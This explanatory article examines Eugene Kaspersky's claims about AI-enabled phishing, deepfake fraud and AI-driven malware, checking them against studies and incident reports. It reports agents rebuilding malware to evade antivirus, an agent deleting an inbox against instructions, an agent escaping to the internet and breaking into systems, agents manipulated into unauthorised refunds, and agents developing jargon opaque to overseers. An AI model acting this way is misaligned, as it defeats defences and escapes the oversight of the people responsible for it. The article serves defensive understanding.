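# Eugene Kaspersky's warnings about AI-enabled cyberattacks, deepfakes and criminal use of AI

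## Who Eugene Kaspersky is and what he means by artificial intelligence

Eugene Kaspersky (born 1965) is a Russian computer-security specialist and the chief executive of Kaspersky, the Moscow antivirus company. He mocked the business excitement over "AI" in 2016, but in 2025 and 2026 he warned that criminals were putting AI to use faster than defenders could respond. He trained in cryptology, graduating in 1987 from the technical faculty of the KGB Higher School with a degree in mathematical engineering and computer technology, and then worked as a software engineer for the Soviet military. In 1989 a virus called Cascade infected his work computer. He studied it, wrote a program to remove it, and continued doing the same with other viruses as a hobby until 1991, when he left the service to do it for a living.

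Eugene Kaspersky founded his security company in 1997 with Natalya Kaspersky, then his wife, and other colleagues, and has run it since 2007. It sells antivirus software to households, security products to businesses and industrial plants, and research on attackers to companies and governments. In 2025 it had revenue of $836 million and 5,700 employees. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop using its products, citing ties between company officials and Russian intelligence and a Russian law that lets the state compel the company's help. A defence act extended the ban to military computers that December. The European Parliament called the company's products malicious in 2018, but a year later the European Commission said, in reply to a member's question, that it had no evidence of any problem with them. Germany's information-security office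 advised against the software in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. In June 2024 the US government banned its sale, and the company then left the American market. The company denies improper ties to any government.

Kaspersky knows a good deal about attacks because of how his product works. Antivirus software can read any file on the machine it protects, and if customers turn the function on, it reports suspicious files and events to the company's servers. In a September 2016 blog essay, *Laziness, Cybersecurity, and Machine Learning*, Kaspersky wrote that one component of this network processed more than a billion events a day. Few people outside the largest technology firms see so much data. This access also adds to suspicion of the company. In 2014 the software found source code of the Equation Group, a hacking team that researchers link to the US National Security Agency, on an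 agency contractor's home computer and uploaded it as a malware sample. Kaspersky says he ordered the copy destroyed. American newspapers reported that Russian state hackers had used the software to steal the contractor's files, which the company disputes.

He also sells products to protect against the threats he warns about. When he tells an audience that attacks are getting worse, he is both describing his data and advertising his products, and listeners can't easily separate the two. This is a good reason to check his claims against other people's records, but not to think they are false.

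Some terms recur in those claims. Malware is software written to damage, spy on or take over a computer; Cascade was an early example. Phishing is the use of messages or websites that pose as a trusted party to obtain passwords, money or access. Machine learning is software that derives its rules from examples instead of following rules written by hand. Generative AI is machine learning that produces text, code, images, sound or video on request. Most people first encountered it in ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. An AI agent is an AI model that has the tools and permissions to carry out a series of actions by itself. A chatbot can draft an email, but an agent with access to the mailbox can also send it, read the reply and act on it.

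### Two essays from September 2016

Kaspersky wrote *The Artificial ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Bubble and the Future of Cybersecurity* in response to a *New York Times* article about Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for artificial intelligence. He put the term in inverted commas throughout because, he argued, "AI today doesn't exist" outside "the fantasies of futurologists". He compared the boom to "a soap bubble", arguing that investors were paying for machine learning with a new name and slicker marketing. The technique, which he dated to 1959, had flourished since the 1990s.

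Much of the essay is about money. Kaspersky claimed that no significant "AI" security venture had yet made a profit, and that many did not intend to, because their founders wanted a high valuation and a quick sale, which revenue would only hinder. He compared the result to the American mortgage bubble of 2008, but worried more about what would happen after the AI bubble burst. Customers who had bought worthless "AI" would stop listening to anyone who talked about neural networks or behavioural detection, and useful work would lose its funding for years, as it had after an earlier wave of AI companies failed in the 1980s.

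Kaspersky considered machine learning very useful. He wrote that his company analysed about 300 new pieces of malware a day at the start of the century and about 300,000 a day by 2016. The number of analysts had grown only fourfold, so the load per analyst rose about 250 times. Machine learning handled the extra work, and automated systems found 99.9% of the attacks that the company detected.

The *Laziness* essay explains how they do so. In the early 2000s Kaspersky wrote a program that sorted incoming malware into folders by fixed criteria. That stopped being enough because nobody can list every mark of a malicious file in advance. With machine learning, the analyst gives the program examples instead. Kaspersky describes showing it photographs labelled as people, a human face or dogs, and leaving it to classify the rest. This method can fail in ways that a hand-written rule does not. He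 retells the story of a model trained to recognise cows, which did well at first but failed on more complicated pictures because it had learned to recognise the green field behind the cows. In security, criminals also study the detector and change their malware to get past it.

So the model needs constant retraining on fresh data by people who understand both the mathematics and the attackers. Kaspersky gave this as the reason for keeping the main system on the company's servers, where it learns from data from millions of customers' computers. A lighter program runs on each computer in case the connection fails. He wrote that it took ten minutes on average, and occasionally 40 seconds, to get from suspicious behaviour on one computer to an update for all of them. He still called machine learning "not a silver bullet" and wanted other kinds of protection layered around it.

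The two essays are consistent because Kaspersky distinguishes machine learning from true AI. He regards machine learning as automation, in which people choose the task, supply the examples and correct the mistakes. True AI would be able to improve itself forever without human intervention, and might eventually step outside its own algorithms. He called the day this happens "distant – but theoretically likely". In a joking tone, he predicted that it would begin the end of the world as we know it, but added that a programmer might leave a few bugs in the code. In the meantime, he thought people and machines would merge, and that this would be best for humanity.

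Nothing on sale in 2016 met that standard, so his claim that AI did not exist was true, but only because of how he defined AI. The definition does not measure how much harm or good a system that falls short of it can do. A criminal does not need a machine that rewrites itself if an ordinary machine-learning model writes convincing letters. The rest of the field also used the term more broadly. "Artificial intelligence" is an older term than "machine learning", and computer scientists had long treated machine learning as a part of AI. A developer of the rival product VoodooShield commented under the essay that Kaspersky had just boasted of his company's decision trees and boosting (a way of combining many weak classifiers into a strong one), and asked whether that wasn't ML or AI.

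Kaspersky had a commercial interest here too, but in 2016 it gave him a reason to play AI down rather than up. The startups he attacked were selling "AI" protection as the replacement for "traditional" vendors, which meant companies like his.

### After ChatGPT

The company reacted to ChatGPT within two months. Kaspersky's *How ChatGPT will change cybersecurity* (2023), posted on the corporate blog on 24 January, gives nearly the same history as the bubble essay, in which machine learning is about half a century old, but emphasises that its principles had only recently found widespread practical use. Three days later the Cypriot telecoms operator Primetel carried a Kaspersky text under the same title. According to Primetel's *How ChatGPT will change cybersecurity* (2023), the model could create almost any text a user wanted, and criminals were already trying it out for phishing. But at a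 London briefing described in TechHQ's *Kaspersky briefing*, the company's researchers played down talk of security risks from chatbots and suggested that ChatGPT might help by putting security jargon into plain language for executives.

None of that is in Eugene Kaspersky's own words. He did comment in September 2023, in a press release published by Ilonggo Tech Blog (2023) and Cybersecurity Asia. He said that technology was now open to "good guys and bad guys alike" and that traditional cybersecurity was no longer enough. He was promoting cyber immunity, his name for systems designed so that a compromised part cannot do anything outside its permitted behaviour. His remark was mild and concerned technology in general, but the surrounding text places Asia at the forefront of "the AI revolution" and cites a forecast that AI spending there would grow from $9.8 billion in 2023 to $18.6 billion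 in 2026. Seven years earlier, Kaspersky had treated such spending as evidence of a bubble. Now his company's press office cited it in a sales pitch, without the earlier mocking inverted commas.

### The search-engine argument of June 2026

Kaspersky repeated his old scepticism about AI to the Russian news site Gazeta.Ru. Шумейко (2026), in *Евгений Касперский рассказал «Газете.Ru» об изолированном интернете и собственной жизни*, introduced an interview with him on 15 June by listing its questions, including whether AI would conquer the world. Three days later the state-funded broadcaster RT reported remarks he had made to the same site. In RT's *Касперский* (2026), he says that most people know AI as a bot that answers questions and seems very clever, but that it has no intelligence at all. He says it is simply a search engine that cannot think up anything new, and therefore it categorically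 cannot take control.

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An AI model is a search engine, which returns what people have already written.
2. So it cannot devise anything new.
3. Whatever cannot devise anything new cannot take control from people.
4. Therefore AI cannot take control from people.

Kaspersky states every part of this argument except the third step, which his "therefore" requires. He supports the second step with an experience of his own. He invented a puzzle and gave it to an AI, which couldn't solve it because the answer was not on the internet. For that reason, he said, his company still employs mathematicians, who have real intelligence.

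"Search engine" is an inaccurate description of the technology. A language model composes text piece by piece, using numerical weights set during training. Some products add a web search, but the model itself does not work by looking up stored pages. A January 2023 text from Kaspersky's own company described the technology more accurately, as a program that creates almost any text a user wants. Still, a system could write new sentences without producing new ideas, and Kaspersky presumably has new ideas in mind.

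The puzzle is weak evidence that they are missing. RT names neither the puzzle nor the model, and a single failure shows only that one system failed at one task. A single success would refute the universal claim that a machine "cannot devise anything new". Kaspersky has supplied a reasonable test, which is to give the machine a problem whose answer is not on the internet.

Mathematics has many such problems. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It concerns rules that use polynomial formulas to move every point of a space to another point. A rule's Jacobian determinant measures, roughly, how much the rule stretches the space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same everywhere, and not zero, then a second set of polynomial formulas will always undo the first. By July 2026, work with the AI model Fable had produced a counterexample, which shows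 that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To check it, one calculates the determinant, sees that it is constant, and confirms that the formulas send two different points to the same place, which means that nothing can undo them. In "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (July 2026), Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. A search engine could not have found it either, because nobody had written it down before.

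Kaspersky spoke a few weeks before that result came out, but he could have known of an earlier one. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...". Perhaps these proofs only recombine known algebra and geometry, but so do most human proofs. A definition of "new" strict enough to exclude them and save the premise would also exclude most work by the mathematicians Kaspersky employs.

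The second step is therefore false, but this does not mean that AI will take control of anything. The ability to refute a conjecture does not give a machine the desire or the means to rule, and Kaspersky's conclusion might still be right for reasons he did not give.

Even if he had been right about novelty, his conclusion would still depend on the unstated third step, that taking control requires originality. His own career began with a counterexample. Cascade was a fixed program that could not devise anything, yet it copied itself from file to file and interfered with computers without their owners' permission. To take control of a machine, an attacker needs access and a method that works, but the method doesn't have to be new. "Taking control from people" may also mean a loss of human command over society at large. Originality would matter more there, because people would resist and the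 system would have to find ways to overcome their resistance. But people might also hand over control bit by bit, by giving software authority over payments, networks or power stations, in which case the software would not need to invent a way to seize it.

This conclusion is also somewhat at odds with the bubble essay, which called machines slipping out of human control "theoretically likely". The two are consistent if in 2016 he meant a self-improving machine that nobody had built, and in June 2026 he meant only the chatbots of the day. RT's summary, that AI will be everywhere but still unable to take the initiative from people, sounds more sweeping than that. He did not mention permissions in June. By November, according to IT之家's *卡巴斯基CEO警告：AI短期内未必毁灭人类，但正成为黑客新武器* (2026), he was saying that models were still only algorithms but that an agent with enough permissions might press the "red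 button".

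## Deception: AI-written phishing and deepfake fraud

On 24 April 2025 the Press Trust of India (PTI), a news agency, reported remarks Kaspersky had made at GITEX Asia, a technology fair in Singapore. He said that AI was "in the hands of the bad guys" and that "if someone calls you, don't trust anyone". In the Deccan Herald's copy of the report, he adds a joke: "Even if yourself calls yourself, don't trust." A second PTI article, published four days later in The Week as *Eugene Kaspersky sounds alarm on AI-driven cybercrime outpacing traditional defences urges rethink*, omits the joke. According to PTI's paraphrase, his reason for the advice was that deepfakes and AI-aided social engineering are now very advanced. Deepfakes are AI-generated audio, images or video that imitate a real person. Social engineering means deceiving a person, rather than breaking the technology, to get into a system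 or account.

The remark contains three claims: that the fakes are convincing, that they are common, and that people should therefore stop trusting calls the way they normally do. These claims need separate evidence, because convincing fakes may be rare, and even if they are common, there may be a better response than trusting nobody.

### What AI changes in a phishing campaign

Phishers used to have to choose between sending one crude message to a million people and spear phishing, which means researching a few targets and writing to each by hand. AI makes spear phishing nearly as easy as mass phishing.

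Spear phishing starts with research on the target. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues timed themselves doing this by hand for four people. The research took about 23 minutes, and each email took another 10 to write. Their automated tool searched the web, compiled a profile and wrote the message for about four cents. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%.

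Language models write fluently in many languages, so clumsy grammar no longer gives foreign scammers away. Scammers also need a fake website for the email to link to, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 paper, cites experiments in which models cloned trusted sites. According to *How phishers and scammers use AI*, a 2025 post on the Kaspersky company blog, fake sites now have encrypted connections and cookie notices like real ones.

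In June 2026 the company told the Russian news site CNews that in 30 days it had found more than 8,000 phishing emails that attackers had generated with a single web-building platform, Tencent's EdgeOne Pages. The count covers one technique and doesn't show what share of all phishing involves AI. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large, provided the attacker earns back the cost of building the tool.

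### Do people fall for it?

Heiding and colleagues tested their tool on 101 people, recruited around universities with the offer of a $5 gift card. They told the volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails and did not mention phishing. They randomly assigned each person to receive an ordinary scam email, an email written by human experts, an email written by the AI tool, or an AI email that a person checked and could correct. They then measured whether the recipient clicked the link. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, published in a journal in June 2026, reports the same results.

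The largest successor study is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026). They sent emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany as part of the university's regular phishing training. Given only an email address, their software searched the web, built a profile and wrote a message, for about three cents per message. For comparison, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote to 100 people by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

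| Type of email | Clicks, Heiding and colleagues | Clicks, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | not tested | 3.7% |
| Targeted, written by people | 54% | 24.2% |
| Personalised, written by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI, checked by a person | 56% | not tested |

The two studies differ on whether AI matches a human expert. In the smaller one, each group had only about 25 people, so the AI's true click rate could plausibly be between 35% and 73%. The human experts were also at a disadvantage because they wrote one email about interdisciplinary research for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each recipient. In the Braunschweig study, the human expert also wrote individual emails and got more than twice as many clicks as the AI.

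The studies differed in other ways. The Braunschweig staff had received a warning and training material a week before the first email. Czybik and colleagues ran open models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, on their own machines, while Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the strongest models available. By late 2026 both sets of models were out of date, so the human lead in Braunschweig may have shrunk since. On the other hand, the university's spam filter let every test email through, which a criminal could not count on.

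Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate of generic phishing. This estimate may be somewhat too high, because most of the generic emails went to staff for whom the web search had found nothing. Among staff with a public profile, smaller comparison groups clicked on generic emails at rates of 3.3% to 7.6%. Personalisation still helped overall, but more information did not make it work better, and the people with the longest profiles were the least likely to click.

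In a user study from *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants with moderate knowledge of phishing rated AI-written emails as more realistic and less suspicious than real phishing samples. The more personal an email seemed, the less they suspected it. Participants had been asked to judge the emails, so their ratings are weaker evidence than clicks.

Kaspersky's first claim therefore holds for email. AI can get about one in ten forewarned employees to click, for a few cents each. But a click alone doesn't give the attacker a password or a payment, and Kaspersky's advice was about calls, for which the best evidence comes from fraud cases.

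### Fake voices and faces

To impersonate someone on a call, fraudsters collect recordings and photographs, often from the person's own public posts, and use an AI model to imitate the voice or face. They can play a prepared clip or change their own voice and face during a live conversation. They also need a story that gives the victim a reason to pay quickly. The company blog describes a woman in Florida who lost $15,000 in 2025 because she thought she heard her daughter crying after a car accident.

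The blog also reports that dark-web sellers offer live voice fakes from $30 and video from $50, and that such services once cost up to $20,000 a minute. The company has advertised this as "400 times cheaper", a figure that compares the highest old price with the lowest new price for video. The company's experts also suspect that many of the listings are scams aimed at other scammers.

The best-known case is from Hong Kong. In January 2024, a finance employee at the engineering firm Arup received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but was then invited to a video conference where fakes of the finance chief and several colleagues looked and sounded real. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head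 office. Police believed the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from existing footage.

On 5 November 2026, American prosecutors announced charges against three people over a larger scheme, which allegedly targeted thousands of companies and took about $129 million. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the scheme used both voice and video fakes. The alleged victims include hospitals and banks, according to Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026), which gives the sum in Australian dollars. No court has yet tested the allegations.

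*Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts one attempted fraud described in the indictment. On 8 October 2024, an employee of a New York investment bank received an email in the chief executive's name about a deal in progress. It came through an electronic signature service, with a nondisclosure agreement attached, and named an outside lawyer to call later that day. The fake lawyer had a handwritten script. If the employee asked whether anyone else had signed, the lawyer was to reply that the boss had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet. The group wanted about $2.85 million. The employee authorised a transfer, but the bank's back office stopped it.

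AI supplied only part of the deception in these cases. Prosecutors say the group used it to mimic chief executives, but the nondisclosure agreement and the script gave the employee a reason not to ask a colleague, and fraudsters could have used both twenty years ago. *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes the same trick of a false lawyer at Fideuram, a private bank linked to Intesa Sanpaolo, which lost nearly €100 million when its chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer. These cases show that a fake can persuade even a senior banker and lead to very large losses, but not how often fakes succeed, because newspapers rarely report failed calls.

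### How common it is

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which has the latest official American figures, separates out AI for the first time. It covers just over a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, with losses of $20.877 billion. About 2% of the complaints (22,364) mentioned AI, and these accounted for about 4% of the losses ($893 million).

The share is smaller still for the kind of fraud that hit Arup. The FBI calls it business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or a supplier to get a company to send them money. Victims lost $3.05 billion to it in 2025. Only 135 complaints mentioned AI, and they accounted for 1% of the losses, or $30 million, which is not much more than the Arup theft alone.

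These numbers are probably too low because they depend on victims noticing and reporting AI, and victims may miss a good fake. The FBI says many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI was involved. A smaller error runs in the other direction, since a complaint can mention AI even if AI did not cause the loss. The FBI did not use the category in earlier years, so its figures cannot show whether AI fraud is growing. Kaspersky's second claim is therefore unproven for calls. Deepfake fraud happens often enough to cause large losses, but the official count is not evidence that a typical call, or even a typical fraudulent one, is a deepfake.

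Eugene Kaspersky's company was more cautious than he was. In forecasts published on 7 January, Kaspersky (2026) expected deepfakes to become mainstream and easier to make, with novices able to produce one of middling quality in a few clicks. But its researchers thought live face and voice swapping would remain a tool for advanced users. "Wide adoption is unlikely," they wrote, although the risk in targeted attacks would grow. They also named realistic audio as the main thing still to improve, whereas Eugene Kaspersky had told people nine months earlier not to trust a voice on the phone.

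Ciancaglini and Sancho reached a similar view in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, their review of 2025 for the rival security company Trend Micro. They found that some deepfake services had become free and that fraudsters were adding cloned voices and video to their impersonations of executives. They still predicted that criminal AI "won't explode in 2026, but it will get better". The large frauds that came to light in autumn 2026 fit both forecasts, because they targeted companies and people with a lot of money to move, but they do not show whether live fakes have spread more widely.

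### Is "don't trust anyone" good advice?

Kaspersky was surely exaggerating for effect, as his joke about calling yourself suggests. No one could follow the advice literally. A company could not take orders or pay suppliers if its staff disbelieved every call, and a customer who did the same would ignore a genuine warning from the bank.

Distrust is also not enough. The Arup employee distrusted the first message but stopped doubting it after seeing familiar faces. The employee needed a check that did not depend on how real the faces looked.

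A person who receives a request can check it by hanging up and calling back on a number from the company directory or the bank's official website. This works however convincing the fake is, because the fraudster does not control the line. The company blog recommends calling back, along with a code word agreed in advance between relatives. It also suggests asking a caller on video to turn sideways or make a complicated hand movement, which often breaks the image. Unlike the other two checks, this one is likely to become less useful as the software improves.

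The number used to call back must come from somewhere other than the request. At the New York bank, the email itself named the lawyer to call, so the call seemed like a safeguard but was part of the fraud. A call back can also fail if criminals have persuaded a phone company to transfer the victim's number to them. The FBI recorded 971 cases of this crime, known as SIM swapping, in 2025. Large payments should therefore also require approval from a second person whom the caller has not spoken to and cannot swear to secrecy. That is roughly what saved the New York bank. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, argues more generally for institutional rather than digital backstops against deepfakes.

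Neither rule helps much with investment scams, which accounted for $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses. Some of these scams use a fake celebrity, but in many the victim spends weeks talking to an invented friend or adviser, so there is no real person to call back. Kaspersky's advice comes closer to being right for these scams, and the company blog gives a usable version of it, telling readers not to trust an online acquaintance they have never met, especially when the conversation turns to investments.

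## Malware, AI agents and the forecast that came true early

On 23 November 2026 the Russian business magazine Ekspert published a column by Eugene Kaspersky, *Это не наша война* ("This is not our war"). He writes that a year earlier, at one of his company's events, he predicted that attacks using AI would grow over the next five years. He says he was wrong, because criminals did in less than two years what he had expected to take five. Within a month of his talk, he adds, the first reports appeared of AI being used in new attacks, including to develop especially intricate malware.

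He used to say that language models posed no danger in themselves, because an AI that cannot reach the red button will not press it. He changed his mind because of agents, and now thinks that an agent with the right tools and too few limits may well press the button.

### When he made the forecast

The Chinese site IT之家 summarised the column four days later and altered the forecast slightly. It reported that Kaspersky had expected a marked increase after five years, when he had originally expected growth during those years. A forecast of growth can come true early only if it gives a level that the growth will reach. Kaspersky's graphs may have shown one, but his column gives no figures.

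He doesn't name the event either. It may have been the Security Analyst Summit, which Kaspersky (2025), the company, scheduled for 26–29 October 2025 in Khao Lak, Thailand. That date would fit his remark about reports a month later, since the AI developer Anthropic disclosed a largely automated espionage campaign in mid-November. But The Reporter Asia's *Kaspersky at SAS 2025*, a long article about his speech there, mentions neither graphs nor a five-year forecast. It quotes him saying that the industry has to "predict what will happen next" and will face "a rather difficult situation". The event could also have been the company's Horizons conference, held in Madrid from 30 June to 2 July. Without a dated record of the original forecast, only his own recollection supports the claim that events happened sooner than he forecast.

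Criminal use of AI had been reported before his talk. Fraudsters used deepfakes against Arup in January 2024. In April 2025 Kaspersky told PTI that criminals were using AI "more and more", and according to The Week's copy of the report, they were using it to automate attacks. His forecast must therefore have been about how fast this use would grow.

### Four kinds of AI-related malware

Statistics on "AI attacks" often mix four different things:

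- malware disguised as an AI product
- malware that criminals write with AI's help
- malware that calls a model while it is running
- attacks in which an agent carries out many of the steps itself

Uplift is anything AI lets attackers do that they could not do, or not as fast, without it. Disguising malware as an AI product gives them no uplift, though the other three can.

In June 2026 the company told CNews that from January to April its products had detected more than 33,000 attacks on small and medium-sized businesses in which malware was disguised as a popular AI service. This was almost five times as many as in the same months of 2025. Fake versions of ChatGPT made up 42% of the attacks, Claude 24% and DeepSeek 20%. Most of the files were trojans, programs disguised as something useful, and some could download more malware.

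The figure, which rose fivefold in a year, mainly reflects how many people want to install AI products, much as an earlier count of infected game downloads would have reflected the popularity of games. The rise resembles the growth Kaspersky had forecast, but a criminal can name an old trojan "ChatGPT" without using a language model. Some of these criminals may have used AI to build their download pages or write the malware, but the figure does not show how many.

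The company published a larger figure with its forecasts for 2027, of more than 92,000 attacks disguised as AI agents and services (Gibson, 2026, *How AI is driving cybersecurity trends in 2027*). CNews dates these attacks to the first five months of 2026. The company offers the figure as proof that the threat from AI is "already tangible". That is true for a business whose staff download AI tools, but the figure does not show that attackers have become more capable.

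Malware written with AI's help is much harder to count, because the finished program rarely shows who or what wrote it. One known example comes from FunkSec, a group active since late 2024 that uses ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. FunkSec used AI to scale up its attacks, and Kaspersky's summary of the Horizons conference lists AI-powered ransomware among the main themes. Eugene Kaspersky writes in his column that his company found an average of half a million new malicious files a day in 2025, compared with about 300,000 in 2016. That is a modest rise for nine years, and the figures include malware written without AI.

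By July 2025, attackers were already using malware that calls a language model while running. That month, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, a program that attackers had sent to Ukrainian government bodies. Once on a computer, it used a language model hosted online to write commands, then ran them to collect information and documents. The program depended on the hosted model, and the host could cut off access.

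### Attacks run by an agent

The best evidence for Kaspersky's claim comes from attacks in which an agent did much of the work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the first major case in November 2025. It had noticed the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved a few important steps. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the victims. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Can Help Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026) stresses that Anthropic also used AI to detect the campaign, but concedes that the attackers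 were faster.

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. The Russian site SecurityLab, in *Касперский нашёл вредонос?* (2026), describes the part most relevant to an antivirus company. AI agents monitored whether security software was detecting a piece of malware. When it did, they changed the parts that had triggered the detection, rebuilt the malware and sent it out again, repeating this until the detections stopped. The attackers used the rebuilt tools in real attacks, including phishing. Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts.

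In 2016 Kaspersky wrote that criminals study the detector and change their malware to get past it. They used to do this by hand, so each detection slowed them down. According to SecurityLab, Anthropic thinks that attackers could now, at least in theory, change their tools faster than defenders can release new detection rules based on a file's fixed features. SecurityLab's headline suggests that attackers were evading Kaspersky's products, but the outlet notes in the article that Anthropic named no product.

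On 2 November 2026 Kaspersky researchers published an analysis of attacks on educational organisations in Latin America and Africa. According to CNews, the attackers used AI to automate several stages, beginning with reconnaissance. Their main tool was CyberStrikeAI, a publicly available framework. The company calls its study the first detailed technical analysis of a real AI-automated attack on organisations. Anthropic had described such an attack a year earlier, but gave few technical details that other defenders could use.

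The targets suggest that the technique is spreading. A state-backed group targeted banks and government agencies in 2025, and a year later attackers were using a freely available tool against schools or universities. But these few cases cannot show how common such attacks are. Anthropic says its report covers the most notable and unusual misuse of Claude. Anthropic could see what the attackers were doing because the model ran on its servers, but no provider can watch criminals who run a model on their own machines. The published cases therefore probably leave out many others.

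### A Finnish forecast from 2022

A dated forecast makes Kaspersky's surprise at the speed easier to judge. On 13 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the Finnish transport and communications agency Traficom published a study it had commissioned from the security company WithSecure. In *The security threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks*, Aksela, Marchal and colleagues (2022) found little evidence of such attacks apart from impersonation, and sorted future attacks into three periods.

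| Period | What Aksela and colleagues expected | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to December 2024 | Impersonation, spear phishing, password guessing | Arup deepfake fraud, January 2024 |
| December 2024 to December 2027 | Automated information gathering, search for software flaws, and attack campaigns | Espionage campaign using Claude, September 2025 |
| After December 2027 | Attacks that adapt and plan themselves, autonomous malware | Agents rebuilding malware after detection, by August 2026 |

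The forecasts for the first two periods have held up well. Aksela and colleagues also expected states to use AI first and less skilled attackers to follow within five years, which fits the cases so far. But adaptation arrived at least 16 months before their earliest date. One reason they gave for expecting it later was that AI models struggled to produce valid code, which soon stopped being true.

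They also assumed that autonomous malware would have to carry its own model, which would be too large to hide on a victim's computer. Attackers have avoided this problem by keeping the model elsewhere and controlling the attack from outside. The attack must therefore keep communicating with the model, and defenders may notice the traffic. Aksela and colleagues had considered the lack of such traffic a main advantage of autonomous malware. None of these incidents involved a self-spreading worm that plans its own attack, which they thought unlikely "any time soon".

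Kaspersky was right that agents arrived quickly, but the speed looked more surprising than it was because his own forecast allowed five years, until 2030. A study published more than two years before his talk included a forecast that AI attacks would spread among ordinary criminals by the end of 2027.

### The company's forecasts for 2026 and 2027

In January 2026 Kaspersky researchers predicted that attackers would use AI in most stages of an attack, including preparation, searching for weaknesses and deploying tools. They also expected freely downloadable models to approach the best closed ones in many security tasks, and attackers to hide their use of AI. The first prediction was largely accurate. In the activity that Anthropic reported in September, AI helped to set up servers, prepare phishing, maintain access to victims' systems and process stolen data. The prediction about hiding is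 hard to check because attackers who succeeded would leave little evidence of AI use.

The January forecast discussed agents mainly as a help to defenders, who could use them to scan their own networks and gather material for investigations. Two months earlier, Anthropic had described an agent attacking about 30 organisations. In its forecast for 2027, Gibson reports, the company expects attacks through agents to become "commonplace", with people setting the goals and supervising while the model carries out the tasks. It expects this to lower the skill an attacker needs. Eugene Kaspersky says much the same in his column, where he calls AI "automation on steroids" and says that attackers now rely more on numbers than on skill.

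The company also predicts that attackers will stop depending on AI providers. They can already run open models on ordinary consumer hardware and remove the built-in safeguards. If the prediction is right, banning accounts, as Anthropic did in both of its cases, will stop fewer attacks.

These predictions will be hard to score because the company does not say how many attacks would count as "commonplace". It is also less confident about forecasting than its chief executive was in his graphs. Vladislav Tushkanov, who heads its AI research centre, says that exact predictions even a year ahead have become nearly impossible because "what used to take years now happens in weeks".

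### Who presses the red button?

Kaspersky's old argument was too reassuring even about chatbots, because a model with no access to anything can still write a phishing email for a person to send. So the safety of an isolated model depends on what people do with its answers.

His new argument covers two situations that call for different remedies. In one, a business gives an agent access to its systems, and the agent makes a mistake or an outsider manipulates it. The business can reduce this risk by limiting the agent's access. In the other, a criminal runs the agent and gives it every permission the criminal has. IT之家 took Kaspersky to mean the criminal's agent, but his column fits both readings.

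The permissions a business gives an AI agent matter a great deal. The Kaspersky company blog gives the example of an agent that outsiders trick into paying unauthorised refunds. The trick works because the agent can issue payments, although it only needed to read the records. With read-only access, the agent could still be tricked, but it couldn't pay the refunds.

But permissions are only part of the danger, because an agent can also ignore its instructions. Another post on the Kaspersky blog describes an agent called OpenClaw, which deleted every email in its owner's Gmail inbox even though the owner had explicitly told it to wait for confirmation before doing anything.

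A capable agent may also gain access that nobody meant to give it. Gibson's article mentions a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent found a loophole that let it reach the internet, and then broke into the systems of several organisations. The company calls the agent an "accidental culprit". A list of the permissions its developers intended would have understated what the agent could do. The case also fits badly with Kaspersky's claim in June that AI is a search engine and so cannot take control.

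He had been more careful in May. When Ekspert (2026) asked whether it was safe to hand control to AI with a security system like his in place, he answered "yes and no". Apart from hacking, he said, an AI might malfunction, or somebody might feed it bad data. In both cases, the danger lies in what the model does with access it legitimately has.

His November column takes account of this, advising readers to treat the language model as untrusted, to assume that outside data may be malicious, and to require a person's approval for anything irreversible. The surrounding software has to enforce that approval so that the agent cannot proceed without it, whereas OpenClaw's owner had only asked the agent to wait.

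People need to understand an action to approve it sensibly, and Kaspersky also worries about this. He cites an experiment by the company Emergence AI in which agents that talked to one another for a long time shortened their messages and developed a jargon that people found hard to follow. An overseer who reads such messages may miss a dangerous plan. Checking the action an agent is about to take, such as a payment or a deletion, is safer than relying on its messages.

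None of this restrains a criminal's own agent, since the criminal has no reason to require approval for harmful actions. Only the model's safeguards, the provider's monitoring or the target's defences can then limit it. The first two do not apply when criminals run open models with the safeguards removed.

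## Whether attackers or defenders gain more, and the case for cyber immunity

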